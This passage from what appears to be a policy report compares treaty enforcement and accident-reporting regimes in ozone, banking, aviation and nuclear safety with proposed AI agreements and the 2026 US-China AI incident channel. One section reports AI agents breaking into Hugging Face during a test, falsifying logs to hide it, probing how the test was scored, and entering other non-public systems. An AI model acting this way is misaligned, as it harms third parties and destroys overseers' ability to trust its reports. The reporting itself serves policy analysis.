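The early grants went to companies that used CFCs, such as makers of spray cans. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) explains that these companies were slow to change as long as Russian plants sold them cheap CFCs. Russia and the donors therefore agreed in October 1998 on a separate plan to pay seven producers to close.

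The parties also set targets for Russia that year. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, Russia was to use no more than 6,280 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1999 and to stop completely by 1 June 2000. The parties would treat it as a member in good standing as long as it met the targets, and would consider restricting its trade if it missed them.

Russia missed its phase-out targets. Its output of CFCs and halons rose from about 14,200 weighted tonnes in 1998 to 29,000 in 2000, perhaps partly because customers were stocking up. But the plants stopped production on 20 December 2000. The companies received $17.3 million once inspectors had confirmed the closures, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for five years. The parties never carried out their threat. In 2002, after Russia's data for 2001 confirmed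 the phase-out, they commended the country in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*.

The management theory explains most of this. Russia was too poor to convert its industry on time and said so. It complied five years late, with about $52 million from the Facility and more from other donors. But the donors also withheld instalments until Russia answered questions, and they paid the producers only after the plants had shut. Where they paid first, they had less control. One maker of medical sprays installed its new equipment but did not switch to the new propellant, and the World Bank's team thought at least part of that grant should be recoverable.

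It also helped that Russia had little to gain by holding out. Other developed countries had already given up CFCs, so Russian producers faced a shrinking market.

### The European Union's failing grade

In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the European Union materially non-compliant, partly because of its exemptions for derivatives. The EU had the money and expert officials to comply but chose not to. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that EU legislators changed the rules to favour bank lending to governments and companies.

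Vague rules explain a smaller part of the grade. The EU let banks split a mortgage into a safe part, which got a low risk weight, and a riskier remainder. The EU thought the Basel text allowed this, but the assessors disagreed. The disagreement ended in 2017, when the Committee added its own version of loan splitting to the standard as an option.

The Basel Committee can publish a bad grade but cannot impose a penalty for it. Its *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) includes a reply in which the EU declines to change its law exempting some derivatives from a capital requirement, on the grounds that the Committee was about to revise that rule. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament called the Committee a body "working without legitimacy". The Committee later completed its revision, but the EU kept the exemptions in the law that took effect in January 2025. Banks must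 now, however, tell their supervisors how much capital the exempted contracts would otherwise require.

According to Bruegel's commentary, investors couldn't easily punish the banks that relied most on the exemptions by charging them more to borrow, because banks published their capital ratios under EU rules and outsiders couldn't tell how much lower each ratio would be under the full Basel standard. Investors also had little reason to try. The EU authorities told the assessors in reply that every bank in the sample would remain well capitalised once the differences were corrected for. The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reported that the credit-rating agency Fitch said European banks had become notably stronger since the crisis, despite the grade.

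Market pressure probably helped to raise capital in general, but it did not get this rule changed. Bruegel's commentary also predicted that the EU would lose influence over future standards, since governments listen more to those that apply what they have agreed. Such a loss is plausible but hard to detect, and the prospect of it did not persuade the EU to drop the exemptions. They are still in place more than ten years later, much as Downs and his co-authors would have predicted.

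### ICAO and Flight MH17

ICAO has stronger powers on paper than either of the other two bodies. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, a state can ask the Council to settle a dispute with another state over what the Convention means or how to apply it. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, or to an arbitration tribunal. Article 87 obliges every member to close its airspace to an airline that defies a final decision. If a state defies one, Article 88 requires the Assembly, in which all members sit, to suspend that state's vote in the Assembly and the Council.

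Governments have used Article 84 only a handful of times since 1944 and have usually settled or dropped their cases. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatar's aircraft. When Qatar complained to the Council, the four states disputed its right to hear the case and appealed to the ICJ. The ICJ rejected their appeal three years after the closure, according to its *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). The countries reconciled in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on whether the closures were legal.

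The Council had therefore never decided the substance of a dispute before the case over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A surface-to-air missile shot the aircraft down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case against Russia in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 *bis*, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Governments had added the article to the Convention after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Russia took part at first but withdrew from the proceedings in 2024.

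In May 2025 the Council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. It issued its full decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September. This is the first appeal on the merits of a Council decision, according to *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025).

The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025) reported that Russia denies shooting the aircraft down and argues that the Convention does not apply in armed conflict. Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026. *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the foreign ministry's complaint that the Council's members are government representatives, not independent judges. That is true and would be a fair objection to any Council ruling, but it doesn't show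 whether this one was wrong. On 5 November the ministry was still promising to use the case to expose the investigators' bias, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

The ruling has no practical force while Russia's appeal is pending. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a Council decision unless the decision concerns whether an airline is obeying the Convention. Article 87 would be of little use even without the appeal, because its penalties apply to airlines and this case concerns a missile attack, not an airline's conduct. If Russia loses in The Hague and still refuses to comply, the Assembly could suspend Russia's vote.

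Governments have acted faster outside this procedure. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council in the October 2022 election and failed to win it back in 2025, though the invasion of Ukraine was probably a bigger reason than the downing of MH17. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk and arrested a journalist on board. The European Union closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines within two weeks, but the ICAO Council did not condemn the act until July 2022.

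### A ladder of responses

Together, the three systems offer escalating responses, from a polite question to expulsion. Only a few of these exist for frontier AI.

| Response | Ozone | Banking | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Committee questions the state | Assessors question the authorities | Auditors question the regulator | US–China channel for incidents |
| Plan | Dated targets | Authorities may promise changes | Regulator promises corrections | None |
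| Conditional aid | Instalments tied to progress | None | Little | None |
| Publicity | Public decisions | Public grade | Red flag on ICAO's website | Some governments publish tests of foreign models |
| Loss of privileges | Limits on trade | None | Other states restrict flights; loss of votes | Chip controls, but not for breaking a safety rule |
| Exclusion | Other parties could treat the state as an outsider | None for weak rules | Other states ban its airlines | None |

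Russia argued in 1995 that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had to try aid and then a caution before they could limit its exports. The parties rejected this argument and used aid and export limits together. This was sensible because each measure made the other more effective.

Milder responses are enough when a state wants to comply or has already done so. In 2009 Russia exported 70 tonnes of HCFCs to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* required no further action, because Russia had since tightened its controls.

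The most severe penalties are hard to use on a large state. Expelling a CFC-producing state from the ozone treaty would have ended its duty to report its emissions without stopping them. Governments can act more easily on their own, as they did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What AI proposals say about breach

The United States and China currently have no agreed limits on frontier AI, so neither can breach them. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties must report on how they apply it and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It sets no penalties and does not require governments to apply it to national security.

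Proposals for stricter agreements rely on harsher penalties. Under the jurisdictional certification plan of Trager and colleagues, a state that stopped meeting the standard would lose its certificate and with it access to other members' markets and chips. The last resort of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is to report an offender to the UN Security Council. An AI version of the agency would need a different last resort, because the United States and China each have a veto on the Council and either could block action against itself.

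*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cap the size of training runs and allow members to take "protective actions" against a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals will deter each other without a treaty by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. The threat may not be believable, because a state would have to be very sure of its evidence before it attacked a nuclear power's data centre.

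The management theory is still useful for some breaches. Many countries would break an AI agreement because they had no trained evaluators, and donors could fund a remedy, as they did in Russia. Rules on computing power would also produce honest disagreements, for example over whether to count the computation that a developer uses to generate training data. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission in 1972 to discuss similar disagreements over their arms treaties in private.

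The commission that handled disputes under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could not settle a deliberate breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty but demanded that the Soviet Union take the radar down. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989, when relations had improved, and later dismantled the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It could not get Russia to stop, and it left the treaty in 2019. In an agreement between two rivals, the injured side has few options between complaining and leaving.

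### When a short breach brings a lasting lead

The United States could wait six years to resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute because one unfinished radar did not change the balance of power. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could wait for Russia to comply because a few more years of CFC production gave it no lasting advantage over other states. In AI, a breach might give a state a lasting advantage even if it stopped as soon as its rival caught it.

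Suppose two states agree to pause AI development, and one of them secretly continues for six months. If each would normally advance by one step a month, the cheater is six steps ahead, and stays six ahead if both then resume at the same speed. Now suppose better AI speeds up research, so that each step adds a twentieth of a step to a state's monthly progress. A year after both resume, the lead has grown to nearly 11 steps.

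North Korea shows how hard it is to undo a breach of this kind. The IAEA reported the country to the Security Council in 1993, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. It has kept its weapons despite years of heavy sanctions since then.

An AI lead may not last as long as the advantage from a nuclear weapon. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. If rivals can keep catching up this quickly, a state gains much less from a secret training run, and ordinary penalties might be enough to deter it. Enforcement would be hardest if AI began to speed up its own development substantially, because a small lead could then grow faster than rivals could close it.

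The agreement could require the cheater to delete its model, but nobody could prove that no copy survived. It could instead let the other state carry out a training run of the same size. That would take away most of the cheater's advantage, and a state that expected this response would have less reason to cheat. But both states would then have a system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Checks during a training run would let the other side act before it ends. The agreement could treat a refused inspection or an undeclared group of chips as a breach, without waiting for proof of what the chips were doing. The response would also have to be much faster than in the earlier cases. Russia's CFC plants closed more than five years after the country asked for relief, and the ICAO Council took over three years to rule on MH17. Both periods are far longer than a frontier training run. The two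 governments would probably have to agree on the penalty in advance and let it take effect automatically. Neither would accept this easily, because a false alarm could trigger the penalty before anyone had time to explain.

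## Warning one another and investigating accidents

A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate against a rival. A quick warning makes the mistake less likely, and an honest inquiry can prevent similar accidents. Rival states have agreed to investigate air crashes together and to warn each other about dangerous naval exercises and leaking reactors.

### Air accident inquiries

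Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry. Annex 13, which ICAO adopted in 1951, sets out the procedure. The lead country must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where the airline is based. The notice gives the type of aircraft, the time and place of the crash, the number of dead and seriously injured, and any dangerous cargo. The lead country must send it even if some details are missing.

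Each notified state may send a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and suggest lines of inquiry. A state whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights. The other states get 60 days to comment on the draft report, and if the lead country rejects a comment, the state that made it can have it attached to the final report. Germany led the inquiry into the 2002 collision over its territory, with representatives from Russia, Switzerland, Bahrain (where the cargo jet was registered) and the United States (where Boeing had built it).

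Annex 13 states that the only purpose of an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A controller who expects investigators to pass his words to a prosecutor will say as little as possible. Courts can still hold their own proceedings, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company over the collision. Investigators had already recommended in October 2002, three months after the crash, that pilots always obey the collision-avoidance device, even when a controller contradicts it. ICAO changed its procedures the following year.

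The United States and China have also worked together under these rules. In March 2022 a Boeing 737 of China Eastern Airlines dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China led the inquiry, American investigators travelled there despite strict pandemic controls, and a laboratory in Washington helped recover the cockpit recording. But China published no final report in the three years after the crash. Under Annex 13, the state leading an inquiry should publish one within a year if possible, and otherwise issue a statement on each anniversary, but the annex gives other states no way to force publication.

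### Learning from near misses

Annex 13 also requires inquiries into serious incidents, such as near collisions between large aircraft. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people almost hit each other. A controller had told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance device commanded a climb, and they followed the controller. Sudden manoeuvres injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators published their final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the same conflict between a controller's instruction and a device's command had led to the collision over Germany.

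Most near misses are less dramatic, and nobody else learns of them unless the crew reports them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

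The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports, and other countries have copied it.

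### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

This kind of openness is much harder when a state's own forces caused the crash. On 1 September 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747, flying from New York to Seoul via Alaska, strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet government first said only that the plane had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. It admitted the attack five days later and claimed the flight had been a spying mission.

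Soviet divers recovered both flight recorders that autumn, but the navy kept pretending to search for them. That December, senior officials advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to keep the discovery secret because Western governments could use the tapes to support their own account. ICAO had to conduct its first inquiry without the tapes and could only suggest what mistakes the crew might have made.

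Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, revealed in 1992 that his country had the recorders, and ICAO received the tapes in January 1993. Almost ten years after the shootdown, the tapes showed that the autopilot had held a steady compass heading instead of following the planned route, and that the crew had not noticed for more than five hours. ICAO also concluded that the Soviet air defences had not tried every available way to identify the aircraft.

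Governments agreed on a rule long before they agreed on the facts. In May 1984 ICAO's Assembly unanimously adopted Article 3 *bis*, the article at issue in the MH17 case. It took effect in 1998, once 102 states had ratified it. In 1985 the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan made a more practical agreement to link their air traffic control centres in Anchorage, Khabarovsk and Tokyo by direct telephone. Controllers could then ask each other about a stray airliner before a fighter pilot had to identify it.

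### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range, and their crews sometimes aimed guns at each other or steered on a collision course to make the other ship turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Neither navy wanted a war to start this way, and in May 1972 their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow.

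Ships of the two navies must keep clear of each other, may not simulate attacks, and must use agreed signals to show what they are doing. If a planned exercise on the high seas could endanger ships or aircraft, the navy running it should normally give three to five days' warning. After a collision or other incident, each navy sends its information to the other's attaché, the naval officer at the embassy. The two navies also meet privately every year to review their complaints.

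Sean Lynn-Jones, an American political scientist, argued in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that the agreement worked. According to figures he cites, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the mid-1970s. Improving relations probably explain part of the fall, but the agreement also survived the early 1980s, when relations were much worse. When Soviet ships got in the way of the American search for Flight 007, the US Navy could protest through a channel that both sides already used.

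The agreement covers only the high seas, and it does little to restrain a government that wants a confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed as its own. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic, although the agreement was still in force.

### The nuclear notification convention

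Reactor number four at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away set off radiation alarms, and Sweden began asking its neighbours what had happened. The Soviet government published a few sentences that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. By then, people in several countries had unknowingly been outdoors under the radioactive cloud.

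Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. If a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state, the country where it happened must notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA.

The first notice gives the time, the exact place and the nature of the accident. Further details follow as they become available, including the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, and the measures taken to protect people nearby. A state may mark some of this information as confidential. Each party names an office that can send and receive notices, and the IAEA's own office is open day and night.

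The treaty requires states to report accidents at civilian and military reactors. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, a compromise that made it easier for the nuclear powers to sign. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined within about two and a half years of Chernobyl.

Governments have rarely had to use the convention. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan sent information to the IAEA, but other governments complained that it reached them slowly. That September, governments agreed to strengthen the system. It failed more seriously in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium but no country reported a release. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, where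 Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at Mayak. Russia denied that Mayak was the source.

The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia might have argued that it didn't have to notify other states even if the ruthenium was its own. The convention doesn't say how large a release must be to require notice, and the country with the leak is the first to judge. Other states can detect a failure to notify only because radioactive material can be measured in the air, as CFC-11 can.

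### AI agents in other people's computers

In 2026 AI developers also had accidents that crossed borders, involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

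EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model had already entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June, during training and testing. OpenAI says it found no evidence that patient records were accessed. Australia made the breach public only after the reports about Hugging Face, so weeks, and probably months, had passed. No treaty set a deadline for OpenAI or the American government to tell Australia.

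Agents also got into American government websites, and other laboratories reported similar cases, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian news magazine Veja. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

None of these incidents is known to have caused serious harm, but governments worry that a rival could mistake such a break-in for a deliberate attack. An agent that enters a ministry's computers leaves much the same traces as a human hacker. If an American model got into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Beijing would have good reason to suspect the US government.

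The inquiries that followed were a private version of what Annex 13 requires. In August OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face attack, as did two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Other developers can use such findings to design safer tests. But the outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and no foreign government had a right to take part. Under a rule like Annex 13, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, and an American representative would have joined it with experts from OpenAI.

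### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. China treated the dialogue largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the American side concentrated on national security and risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

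President Trump and President Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. By July the plan was to hold the first meeting in September under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected little more than agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

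The meeting took place in the United States in September, during trade talks a few days before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed at those talks that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

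After the visit, both governments published short texts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
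| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice. This difference could matter later if American officials came to reserve "super intelligence" for the most advanced systems. They might then think an accident with an ordinary model didn't need reporting, while Chinese officials thought it did.

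Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep humans in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not listed these subjects, EconoTimes reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. This was probably the promised November exchange, since the governments had announced no separate date for one as of two days earlier. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The next day, Trump told journalists in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start,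 according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent later mentioned an understanding on military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement.

By the start of December, the two countries had held one round of talks among officials and agreed in principle to a channel, and their leaders had promised more. They had not published rules for the channel. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

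### What the channel still needs

Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has only part of such a system. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control over a model qualifies only if someone is killed or injured, so the law probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the rule is mainly for companies whose own systems fail or are attacked, not for developers whose agents break into someone else's.

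Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that the internal controls companies promised under the White House accord should stop models from unexpectedly entering other systems. Those controls might prevent some incidents, but they can't replace a legal duty to report the rest, because companies have a reason to keep embarrassing accidents quiet. The American pilots' scheme suggests that developers would report more readily if early notice reduced their penalties.

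The two governments also need to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo thinks an agent getting unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would be reported under Triolo's criterion but not under Chan's.

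Suppose a country's developers have 1,000 incidents a year, of which ten are dangerous to the other side. A loose reporting threshold lets through nine of the ten, along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The other government receives about 59 notices a year, of which 15 per cent matter. A strict threshold lets through six of the ten and 1 per cent of the rest. The other government then receives about 16 notices, of which nearly 40 per cent matter, but four dangerous incidents go unreported. Officials who expect false alarms may react slowly to a real one, so two levels of notice might work better than one. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, suggests that anything touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Lesser incidents could stay with technical staff.

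As of mid-November, no public document said who would answer a call. Bessent leads the American side and the Chinese commerce ministry speaks for China on the trade talks, but neither a treasury nor a commerce ministry is an obvious place to judge whether an agent is out of control. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so each country needs people on duty overnight. Triolo suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators take the calls. The two militaries are further along on their own crisis channel. A working group met in Washington on 2–3 November with a named official leading each side, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

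A notice could give away secrets, since an accident shows what a model can do and where its safeguards failed. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect such information. Under the nuclear convention, the first notice covers only what the other country needs to protect itself. An AI equivalent could give the time of the accident, the systems affected, whether the agent is still active, and how to recognise and block its traffic, but leave out how the developer built the model.

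The receiving government would also have to believe the notice. A state could use the channel to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident. A warning that arrives early and helps the victim stop the intrusion is harder to fake than a later apology, which is another reason to include technical details. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond to a notice, so either could still misread a technical fault as an attack.

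### Whether the channel can grow

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than September's modest results. He believes the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, and neither wants to help the other. He still sees some value in talking. The administration also wants to keep the talks narrow, and Kratsios said after the summit that they must not drift towards global governance, Stan reports.

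Others think the narrow start could lead to broader cooperation. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. In China, Xiao argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects, such as safety testing, joint exercises and incident communication.

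The history of contacts between the two countries supports McGuire. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to treat contact as a reward for good relations, whereas the Americans want it most when relations are bad. The AI dialogue faces the same problem because it began inside the trade talks and could end if the trade truce collapses. The current truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Beijing has threatened to retaliate against the latest American chip controls.

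But the channel doesn't have to grow much to be useful. The Incidents at Sea Agreement hardly changed after a short protocol in 1973 extended some of its protection to civilian ships. Officers from the two navies kept meeting through the worst years of the 1980s, partly because they had routine complaints to discuss every year and did so away from the diplomats. The AI channel would handle only serious incidents, so its staff might go a year or more without a real notice. Regular test messages and joint exercises would keep them in practice, and a separate office outside the trade talks would give them a better chance of keeping their jobs through the next dispute over chips.

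## Military exemptions and open conflict

American and Soviet naval officers could keep meeting through the 1980s partly because they discussed only how ships should operate at sea. Governments similarly made the aviation and ozone rules easier to accept by leaving out most military activity.

### Bombers and halon

Article 3 of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), the text of the Chicago Convention, limits the treaty's rules to civil aircraft. ICAO's standards do not bind state aircraft, which include military, customs and police aircraft. A state aircraft needs permission to fly over another country, and a government's rules for its own state aircraft must show "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft. Under Article 89, the Convention does not restrict what belligerents or neutrals do in a war. A state can claim the same freedom by declaring a national emergency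 and notifying the ICAO Council.

In 1944, during the Second World War, no government would have let foreigners set standards for its bombers. Exempting military aircraft did little harm to the civil system, because air forces use different aircraft and crews, and a badly maintained fighter mostly endangers its own pilot.

The Montreal Protocol has no general exemption for armed forces, but its definitions met most of their needs. Armed forces relied heavily on halons to put out fires. If a shell hits a tank, an automatic halon system can extinguish a fuel fire in about a quarter of a second without poisoning the crew. Developed countries had to stop making halons by 1994, unless the other parties approved new production for an essential use. Armies with enough halon in storage did not need that approval, because the Protocol counts production and trade, not use. A country with 1,000 tonnes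 in storage can use all of it and still report zero consumption. The Pentagon built up a reserve in Virginia, partly from retired equipment. European law lets armed forces keep halon in some vehicles, ships and aircraft into the 2030s.

The danger from halon stocks shrinks as armies use them up, but the danger in aviation is permanent because military and civil aircraft share the sky. In March 2014, a Scandinavian Airlines jet with 132 passengers nearly collided near Malmö with a Russian reconnaissance plane that was not transmitting its position. Air defences are deadlier. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and Iranian missiles shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020, killing 176.

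### Russian aviation since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested all three systems. Russian airlines were leasing about 500 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, from foreign companies. Most were on the registers of Bermuda and Ireland, whose authorities certified them as airworthy. The European Union gave the leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts, and Bermuda and Ireland suspended the certificates because they could no longer oversee the aircraft properly.

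On 14 March President Putin signed a law that let the airlines register the planes in Russia and fly them on Russian certificates. Many of the planes then had two registrations, which Article 18 of the Convention forbids. The rule makes clear which regulator has to inspect an aircraft.

In June 2022 ICAO gave Russia a red flag like the one it had given Thailand. That autumn its Assembly endorsed the Council's finding that Russia had broken the Convention by registering the aircraft twice and by violating Ukraine's airspace. Russia also fell six votes short of keeping its Council seat there. None of this returned an aircraft, and the owners recovered more through insurance. Russian insurers used state money to buy some of the planes from 2023 onwards, and in June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Western insurers owed the leasing companies more than $4.5 billion.

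Western governments closed their airspace to Russian airlines, and Russia closed its own to theirs. The closures lengthened Finnair's flight from Helsinki to Tokyo from about nine hours to thirteen. Boeing and Airbus also stopped supplying parts to Russian airlines. At ICAO's 2025 Assembly, Russia argued that such sanctions endangered safety and should end. The argument has some merit because passengers on a poorly maintained aircraft did not choose the war, but Russia had weakened it by keeping planes that their regulators could no longer inspect.

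The war has also disrupted satellite navigation. Jammers drown out the weak signals that aircraft use to find their position, and "spoofing" replaces them with false ones. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because they could not use satellite signals to land. The airline stopped flying there for a month, until the airport had an approach that used ground beacons. Estonia accused Russia of a deliberate attack, but Finland's transport agency thought the interference was probably a side effect of Russia's defences against Ukrainian drones. If the agency is right, the incident shows a weakness of military exemptions, because a state that is only protecting its own bases can make civil flying less safe in a neighbouring country. ICAO's Assembly condemned the interference from Russia in October 2025 but had no way to stop it.

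Accident investigation held up better. On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences, firing at Ukrainian drones, damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan led the inquiry under Annex 13, and Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil, where the aircraft was built, took part. Brazilian specialists read the flight recorders. In October 2025, less than ten months after the crash, Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded near the plane. By contrast, Moscow had hidden the recorders from Korean Air Lines Flight 007 for nine years.

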